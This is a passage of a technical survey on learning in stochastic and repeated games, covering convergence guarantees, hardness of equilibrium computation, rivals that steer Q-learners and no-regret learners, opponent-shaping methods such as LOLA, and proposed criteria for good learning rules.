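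$$\pi(s)\leftarrow\pi(s)+\alpha_k\,[\,\mathrm{br}_\varepsilon(q(s,\cdot))-\pi(s)\,]$$

The action values change fastest, the policy more slowly, and the state values slowest of all. Since the learners actually play the policies they store, the theorem applies to their current policies and not only to averages. In two-player zero-sum games, and in common-interest games with any number of players, the most that a player could gain in the long run by deviating is

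$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,r_{\max},$$

where r_max is the largest absolute expected payoff in a round. In their simulations, with ε = 0.002, γ = 0.8 and payoffs of at most 1, this is 0.1. The actual gains fell below that limit within ten million rounds, and in zero-sum games the method performed about as well as the 2021 one.

The proof for common-interest games relies on the epsilon-greedy response. Moving towards it never lowers a learner's expected payoff as measured by its current action values. The players' estimates of long-run payoff can therefore fall only because of estimation errors, and under an extra condition on the learning rates, the total effect of later errors goes to zero. Because the estimates are bounded and eventually cannot fall noticeably, they must converge. Moving towards a smoothed best response can lower expected payoff, because that response gives up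 some payoff to randomise. Donmez and colleagues give this proof in detail but give only the main steps for zero-sum games, which closely follow the earlier work.

The theorem requires that every state can follow every other in a single round, whatever the players do. This excludes the example with states A and B. It also excludes repeated games in which players remember the last round, because the players' actions alone determine the next state in those games.

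### Why general-sum games are harder

Computing a Nash equilibrium is hard even in one-shot games, so a weaker target for learners is a coarse correlated equilibrium. In this equilibrium, a common signal recommends an action to each player, and nobody gains by deciding, before seeing the recommendation, to ignore it. Such an equilibrium is easy to compute in a one-shot game. In *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2023), Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang proved that the problem becomes hard in stochastic games if the recommendations may depend only on the current state. Computing such a stationary equilibrium is PPAD-hard even approximately, with two players, a fixed discount factor and a fixed accuracy.

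Their result holds even when only one player moves in each state. A signal then has no moves to coordinate within a state, so a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium. Unless PPAD-hard problems have fast solutions, no learning rule can quickly find either kind of stationary equilibrium in every general-sum stochastic game.

The theorem does not rule out fast methods for some classes of games, such as zero-sum games, or rules that converge in the limit without a guarantee of speed. It also does not apply to policies that depend on the round number. With a discount factor of 0.5, rounds after the tenth carry only 0.1% of the total weight, so two players can work backwards from a distant last round and solve an easy problem for each round. Daskalakis and colleagues give a decentralised algorithm that learns such policies efficiently with any number of players, if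 the players share a source of randomness.

Another goal is for every player to have low regret. A player's regret is how much more the best alternative policy would have earned against the same play by the others. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (Foster, Golowich and Kakade, 2023) proves that, unless PPAD-hard problems can be solved in polynomial time, no polynomial-time algorithm that players run independently gives all of them vanishing average regret in every general-sum stochastic game. This holds even if the algorithm's designer knows the game and there are only a few players. If the game is unknown, the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with the number of players, however much computing power they have. Both results hold even if one central program controls all the players.

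The alternatives in this definition include policies that react to the history of play. A deviating player can watch the others' moves, infer which of the policies used during learning they are following, and respond to it. Foster and colleagues show that policies with no profitable deviation of this kind would yield an approximate Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game, so finding them quickly would solve a problem that theorists believe has no fast solution.

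The theorem does not apply if the alternatives depend only on the current state and round, and efficient algorithms exist for that weaker standard. The theorem also leaves open what learners can do in games with more structure. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* studies games in which each player has its own state, which only that player's actions affect, but payoffs can depend on everyone's states and actions. One example is robots that move separately but compete for the same space.

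In these games, a player's long-run average payoff depends linearly on the share of rounds it spends in each combination of its own state and action. The players can therefore treat the stochastic game as a one-shot game with fixed payoffs, in which each chooses these shares. Each player sees only its own state, actions and payoffs, and learns its own transition probabilities as it plays. It updates its policy in every round, without the phases or signals that earlier methods needed.

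After a start-up period, each player's average regret against any fixed stationary policy falls roughly as 1/√T over T rounds, and joint play approximates a coarse correlated equilibrium. The time needed depends on how long each player takes to visit its own states. Ten players with five states each have almost ten million joint states, but each player has to explore only its own five. For the current policies to converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, the payoffs must also satisfy a stability condition.

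## A learner facing a player that anticipates its learning

The learners in the earlier sections adapt to each other, but none of them plans around how its opponent learns. A rival that knows a learner's learning rule can steer the learner, because the rival's action in this round changes the learner's Q-values and therefore the learner's later actions.

### The learner as the rival's environment

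Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin (2024), in *Strategizing against Q-learners*, consider a learner without memory that plays a smoothed best response to its Q-values. The rival knows the game, the learner's payoffs, its learning rate, its temperature and its starting values, and it sees both players' actions. It can therefore repeat every update and always knows the learner's table z. The past affects the learner's next action only through z, so the rival faces an MDP whose state is the learner's table:

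$$V(z)=\max_a\sum_b\sigma(b\mid z)\,\big[\,u(a,b)+\gamma V(z_{ab})\,\big]$$

Here σ(b | z) is the probability that the learner plays b, u is the rival's payoff, and z_ab is the learner's table after it updates on actions a and b. The learner's policy keeps changing but its rule does not, so the rival's problem meets the condition that the learner's problem violates.

Suppose a learner plays the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. It has α = 0.1, looks only at one-round payoffs and never explores. It values cooperating at 3 and defecting at 1, as coupled learners can, so it cooperates as long as its value for cooperating stays above 1. The rival defects whenever that value will still be above 1 afterwards, and otherwise cooperates.

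| Rounds | Rival | Rival's payoff per round | Learner's value of cooperating afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | defects | 3.5 | 1.05 |
| 11 | cooperates | 3 | 1.24 |
| 12–13 | defects | 3.5 | 1.01 |
| 14 | cooperates | 3 | 1.20 |
| 15 | defects | 3.5 | 1.08 |
| 16 | cooperates | 3 | 1.28 |

Play settles into a 13-round cycle in which the learner always cooperates and the rival defects eight times. The rival averages 3.31 a round and the learner 1.15, whereas each would earn 1 in the stage-game equilibrium. No plan could earn the rival much more. While the learner keeps cooperating, its average payoff equals the average value it assigns to cooperating, which must exceed 1. The rival must therefore cooperate in more than a third of rounds, so it cannot average more than 3.33.

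Exploration makes steering harder. If the learner explores by defecting in a round when the rival cooperates, its value of defecting rises from 1 to 1.25 and it starts to defect. The rival then has to defect too, earning 1 a round, for 8 to 31 rounds until the learner prefers cooperating again. But if the learner starts with a value of 0 for cooperating and never explores, the rival cannot make it cooperate at all.

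Arslantas and colleagues solved the rival's problem approximately by dividing each Q-value's range into 100 intervals. In a prisoner's dilemma with a temperature of 0.01, the rival's average payoff rose from 0.104, when it was also a Q-learner, to 0.205. The frequency of cooperation fell from 95% to 60%, because the rival got the learner to cooperate while defecting itself. In a zero-sum game with four actions, the rival's payoff rose from 0.447 to 0.534. Their theoretical bound on the approximation error is uninformative here because, for payoffs between 0 and 1, it is about 177, while the largest possible discounted payoff is 5. The simulated gains don't depend on the bound, since the rival earned them with the approximate policy, and an optimal policy would earn at least as much.

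### Exploiting no-regret learners

The steered Q-learner would have averaged 1.96, 0.81 more than it earned, if it had always defected against the same opponent moves. A no-regret learner avoids this kind of loss because its average regret against the best single action goes to zero.

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) compares what a rival can earn against a no-regret learner with the rival's Stackelberg value. This is the most the rival could earn in one round by announcing a policy, possibly a random one, to which the learner then best responds. It is at least as high as the rival's payoff in any Nash equilibrium. The paper proves that if none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated, the rival can get an average payoff per round arbitrarily close to this value. The rival only has to keep playing the policy it would have announced, adjusted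 slightly so that the reply it wants is the learner's only best response.

They also prove that the rival cannot do better than the Stackelberg value if the game is constant-sum or the learner has only two actions. In the prisoner's dilemma that value is 1, so the steering above would fail against a no-regret learner. Steering can succeed when the learner has three actions, as a game based on theirs shows. The rival chooses the row, and its payoff is listed first.

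| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The rival wants the learner to play Right while the rival plays Bottom. If the rival commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner prefers Middle, and if it commits to Bottom less often, Right earns the rival nothing on average. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0. But suppose the learner always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far. Over 1,000 rounds, the rival plays Top 500 times and then Bottom 500 times.

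| After round | Total for Left | Total for Middle | Total for Right | Learner plays next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 505 | 0 | −495 | 0 | Right |
| 1,000 | −495 | 0 | 0 | |

Middle is the best reply to Bottom, but it takes the whole second half to make up for its losses in the first. The learner plays Right for about 495 rounds, and the rival averages 0.99 a round. The result holds for all mean-based learners, which rarely play an action whose total payoff is far below the best. These learners include multiplicative weights, one of the most common no-regret algorithms.

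The learner has no regret in this example because it earns 0 in total and no single action would have earned more. But it would have gained 495 by playing Middle in every round where it played Right. A no-swap-regret learner makes such gains vanish too, and Deng and colleagues prove that a rival cannot earn more than its Stackelberg value against such a learner. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) adds that this protection can take effect very slowly, and that games with private information need a stronger condition.

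Finding the best way to steer a learner can be computationally hard. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) that no polynomial-time method comes within a fixed loss per round of the best plan against a mean-based learner in every game, unless P = NP. This extends a result for multiplicative weights from *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025). In small games, the best plan can still be computed against learners that respond only to how often the rival has chosen each action, as in fictitious play. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) gives an exact method for this. By its formula, 1,000 rounds take about eight million steps when each player has two actions, but about 10³³ when each has ten.

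Not knowing the learner's payoffs is a more serious obstacle for the rival. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) shows that such a rival cannot steer the learner to the Stackelberg outcome if it knows only that the learner has no regret. The rival can do so if it also knows that the learner uses one of certain gradient-based rules, because it can then infer the payoffs from the learner's behaviour.

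Results for two players do not always carry over to larger games. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example in which a rival facing two no-regret learners earns less than its Stackelberg value. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) shows that a fast method for protecting learners from manipulation in every larger game would also quickly find approximate Nash equilibria, which theorists believe is impossible. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) finds that when players have budgets, the property that prevents manipulation no longer guarantees low regret.

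### What a player gains by abandoning the rule

The rationality ratio measures what a player gains by abandoning a rule while the other player keeps it. A rule is c-rational if this ratio never exceeds c. Regret matching is a no-regret rule that chooses each action with a probability proportional to how much more that action would have earned so far than the player's actual choices did. Assuming positive payoffs, Bajaj and colleagues prove that regret matching, like fictitious play, is not c-rational for any c.

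Their game for regret matching shows why. Set c = 9:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 50, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 51, 1 | 5, 5 |

Bottom is always better for player 1, so two learners end up playing Bottom and Right, and each earns 5. If player 1 instead plays Top forever, player 2 learns to play Left and player 1 earns 50. Replacing 50 and 51 with larger numbers can make the ratio between player 1's payoffs in these two cases arbitrarily large.

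The same argument applies to every no-regret rule, including no-swap-regret rules. A no-swap-regret rule limits player 1 to its Stackelberg value, but in this game that value is more than ten times the equilibrium payoff. Any rule that is rational in Bowling and Veloso's sense has the same weakness, since a rival can settle on a stationary policy and wait for the learner to adapt.

Under Bajaj and colleagues' modified rules, a player punishes any departure from the rule by permanently holding the other player's payoff as low as possible. In Rational Generalized Fictitious Play, the players first try every combination of actions in a fixed order, so that both know the whole game. They then use fictitious play, and each checks that the other follows the rule. If one player departs before the other has seen all of its payoffs, the punishing player treats the unseen payoffs as zero until it sees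 them.

Rational Regret Matching has to detect when the other player departs from a random policy, and a single action is not enough to show this. Both players therefore keep their probabilities fixed for an epoch, then compare the other's choices with the predicted frequencies. The allowed difference shrinks over time, so epochs have to grow. With the paper's settings, the tenth epoch lasts about 1,000 rounds and the hundredth about 127,000.

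Both rules are 1-rational if a player who follows them earns at least as much as it could secure against the harshest single punishing action, although for regret matching this is guaranteed only with high probability. In one simulated game, a player earned 25.3 when both players used the modified fictitious play. A player who abandoned the modified version earned 1.2, while one who abandoned ordinary fictitious play earned 99.3.

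Some games have no c-rational rule if players don't see each other's payoffs. The proof uses two games that look identical to player 1. Player 2's behaviour is a deviation in only one of them, so player 1 cannot tell whether to punish.

### Shaping the other player's learning

A player can also take account of the other's learning without solving the full planning problem. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method known as LOLA, in which each player adjusts its policy in the direction that would raise its payoff after the other's next learning step. If θ¹ and θ² are the players' policies and V¹ and V² their discounted payoffs, player 1 updates

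$$\theta^1\leftarrow\theta^1+\delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1+\delta\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1\big)^{\!\top}\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2,$$

where δ and η are step sizes. The first added term is ordinary learning. The second measures how player 1's policy changes the direction in which player 2 learns, weighted by how much player 1 gains from each change in player 2's policy.

Foerster and colleagues tested this in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3, a discount factor of 0.96 and players that remembered only the previous round. In 50 training runs with exact gradients, they classified 81% of the shaping learners' policies as tit-for-tat, and the learners averaged −1.06 a round, close to full cooperation. For two ordinary gradient learners, the share of tit-for-tat was 20.8% and the average payoff was −1.98, so they almost always defected in practice. When the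 learners had to estimate the gradients from play, the share of tit-for-tat among shaping learners fell to 66.4%.

In a separate test they matched different rules:

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| Shaping | Ordinary | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| Shaping | Shaping | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| Shaping | Shaping that expects shaping | −1.14 | −1.17 |

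A player facing a shaping learner does best by shaping too, at least among these three rules. An ordinary learner also earns more against a shaping learner than against another ordinary one, although it gets the smaller share of the gain. LOLA's main limitation is that it needs the other player's policy, or an estimate of it, and assumes that player follows a particular learning rule. In a more complex game in which players collect coins, estimating the policy reduced the share of collected coins that matched the player's own colour from about 80% to 60%.

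Later methods dropped the explicit model. Lu and colleagues introduced model-free opponent shaping in 2022, as *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts. The shaping player treats a long series of the other's updates as one task and learns from its own total reward. Meulemans and colleagues applied a similar idea in 2025 with learning-aware policy gradients. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) summarises Meulemans and colleagues' explanation of why this leads to cooperation. A learning-aware player extorts an ordinary learner by making cooperation worthwhile for the learner while keeping most of the gain. When two learning-aware players meet, each pushes the other towards cooperating.

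Weis and colleagues show that players need not be divided into learners and shapers. They trained small recurrent networks on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. The payoffs in each round are 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 2 for exploiting a cooperator and −1 for being exploited. Each network plays half of its games against another learning network and half against random policies that remember only the previous round. It receives the whole history of the game but no indication of which type of opponent it faces, so it must infer the opponent's policy and adapt to it during the game, which is called in-context learning.

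The networks learned to cooperate, but they defected when they trained only against each other or were told whom they faced. To test the mechanism, Weis and colleagues froze a network trained only against random policies and trained a new one against it. The new network learned to exploit the frozen one's adaptation. It earned about 1.25 a round with a standard training method, above the 1 from mutual cooperation, and about 0.9 with their own model-based method. When two of these exploiting networks then trained together, they moved towards cooperation.

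The main result held across ten random seeds for both methods, but in the last step of the test, networks trained with the standard method sometimes fell back to mutual defection. The experiments cover only one small game, so they don't yet establish that varied partners produce cooperation in general. They do show that independent learning can be enough for cooperation, because the standard method treats other players as part of the environment.

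### Better goals for a learning rule

Powers and Shoham criticised Bowling and Veloso's two goals in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (2004). They saw no reason to single out stationary opponents, since others, such as players that follow simple programs with a few internal states, may matter as much or more. They found convergence to a stationary policy especially hard to justify. Tit-for-tat, which they don't count as stationary because it reacts to the past, earns 3 against itself in a prisoner's dilemma whose stage-game equilibrium pays 1. In Chicken, a player earns 4 for daring while the other yields, 1 for yielding to a daring player, 2 if both yield and 0 if both dare. Two players who take turns daring average 2.5, while two who use the same stationary policy average at most 2.08.

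Their objection also applies to no-regret learning, because regret leaves out the effect of the learner's actions on the opponent's later moves. Against tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, a no-regret learner has to defect in all but a vanishing share of rounds, since defecting earns more than cooperating against any fixed sequence of the opponent's moves.

Powers and Shoham proposed three requirements on payoffs, which a rule must meet within a reasonable number of rounds:

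- Against a chosen class of opponents, it earns nearly as much as a best response.
- Against a copy of itself, it earns nearly as much as in some Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for everyone.
- Against anyone, it earns nearly the amount it can guarantee itself.

Their algorithm meets these requirements for stationary opponents. It begins with its Stackelberg policy, tests whether the opponent is stationary, and switches to a safe policy if its payoff drops too low. In a tournament across many kinds of games, it scored highest against every opponent except itself, against which it came a close second. A player that always used its Stackelberg policy scored well against the adaptive learners but came near last against itself. A player must know the game and see the opponent's actions to run the algorithm, so an independent learner cannot use it.

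Brafman and Tennenholtz's learning equilibrium sets a different standard, in which no player gains by switching to another learning rule. The 1-rational rules meet this standard under their conditions. But the standard alone doesn't ensure good payoffs, since two players who always defect also meet it. Powers and Shoham's second requirement doesn't ensure them either. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the stage game, and in the repeated game, even an equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for everyone can leave one player with little more than 1. According to Foerster and colleagues, Brafman and Tennenholtz's construction also requires being able to compute and list all of a game's Nash equilibria.

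### The case for simple independent learners

A defender of independent learning can reply that a rival needs a great deal of information to exploit the learner. The rival that Arslantas and colleagues study knows the learner's payoffs and every parameter of its rule. Firms rarely publish such details, although a rival might guess them if everyone used the same standard software. The better alternatives to independent learning also need information that independent learners lack. For example, a player needs to know the other's payoffs to punish it, or the other's policy to shape its learning.

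Steering can also benefit the learner. In one of Arslantas and colleagues' experiments, a strategic player had the same goals as two Q-learners, and steering raised everyone's average payoff from 0.159 to 0.240. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) applies the same MDP construction to a route recommender that steers Q-learning drivers to reduce congestion.

A designer worried about exploitation could switch to a no-swap-regret rule, which can still learn independently, using only the learner's own payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, two no-swap-regret learners do not cooperate and earn 1 a round, while two coupled Q-learners earn about 2.85 at ε = 0.1. The Q-learner's mistake makes it exploitable but also lets two of them cooperate. The choice between the rules therefore depends on how likely the learner is to meet a rival that knows how it learns.
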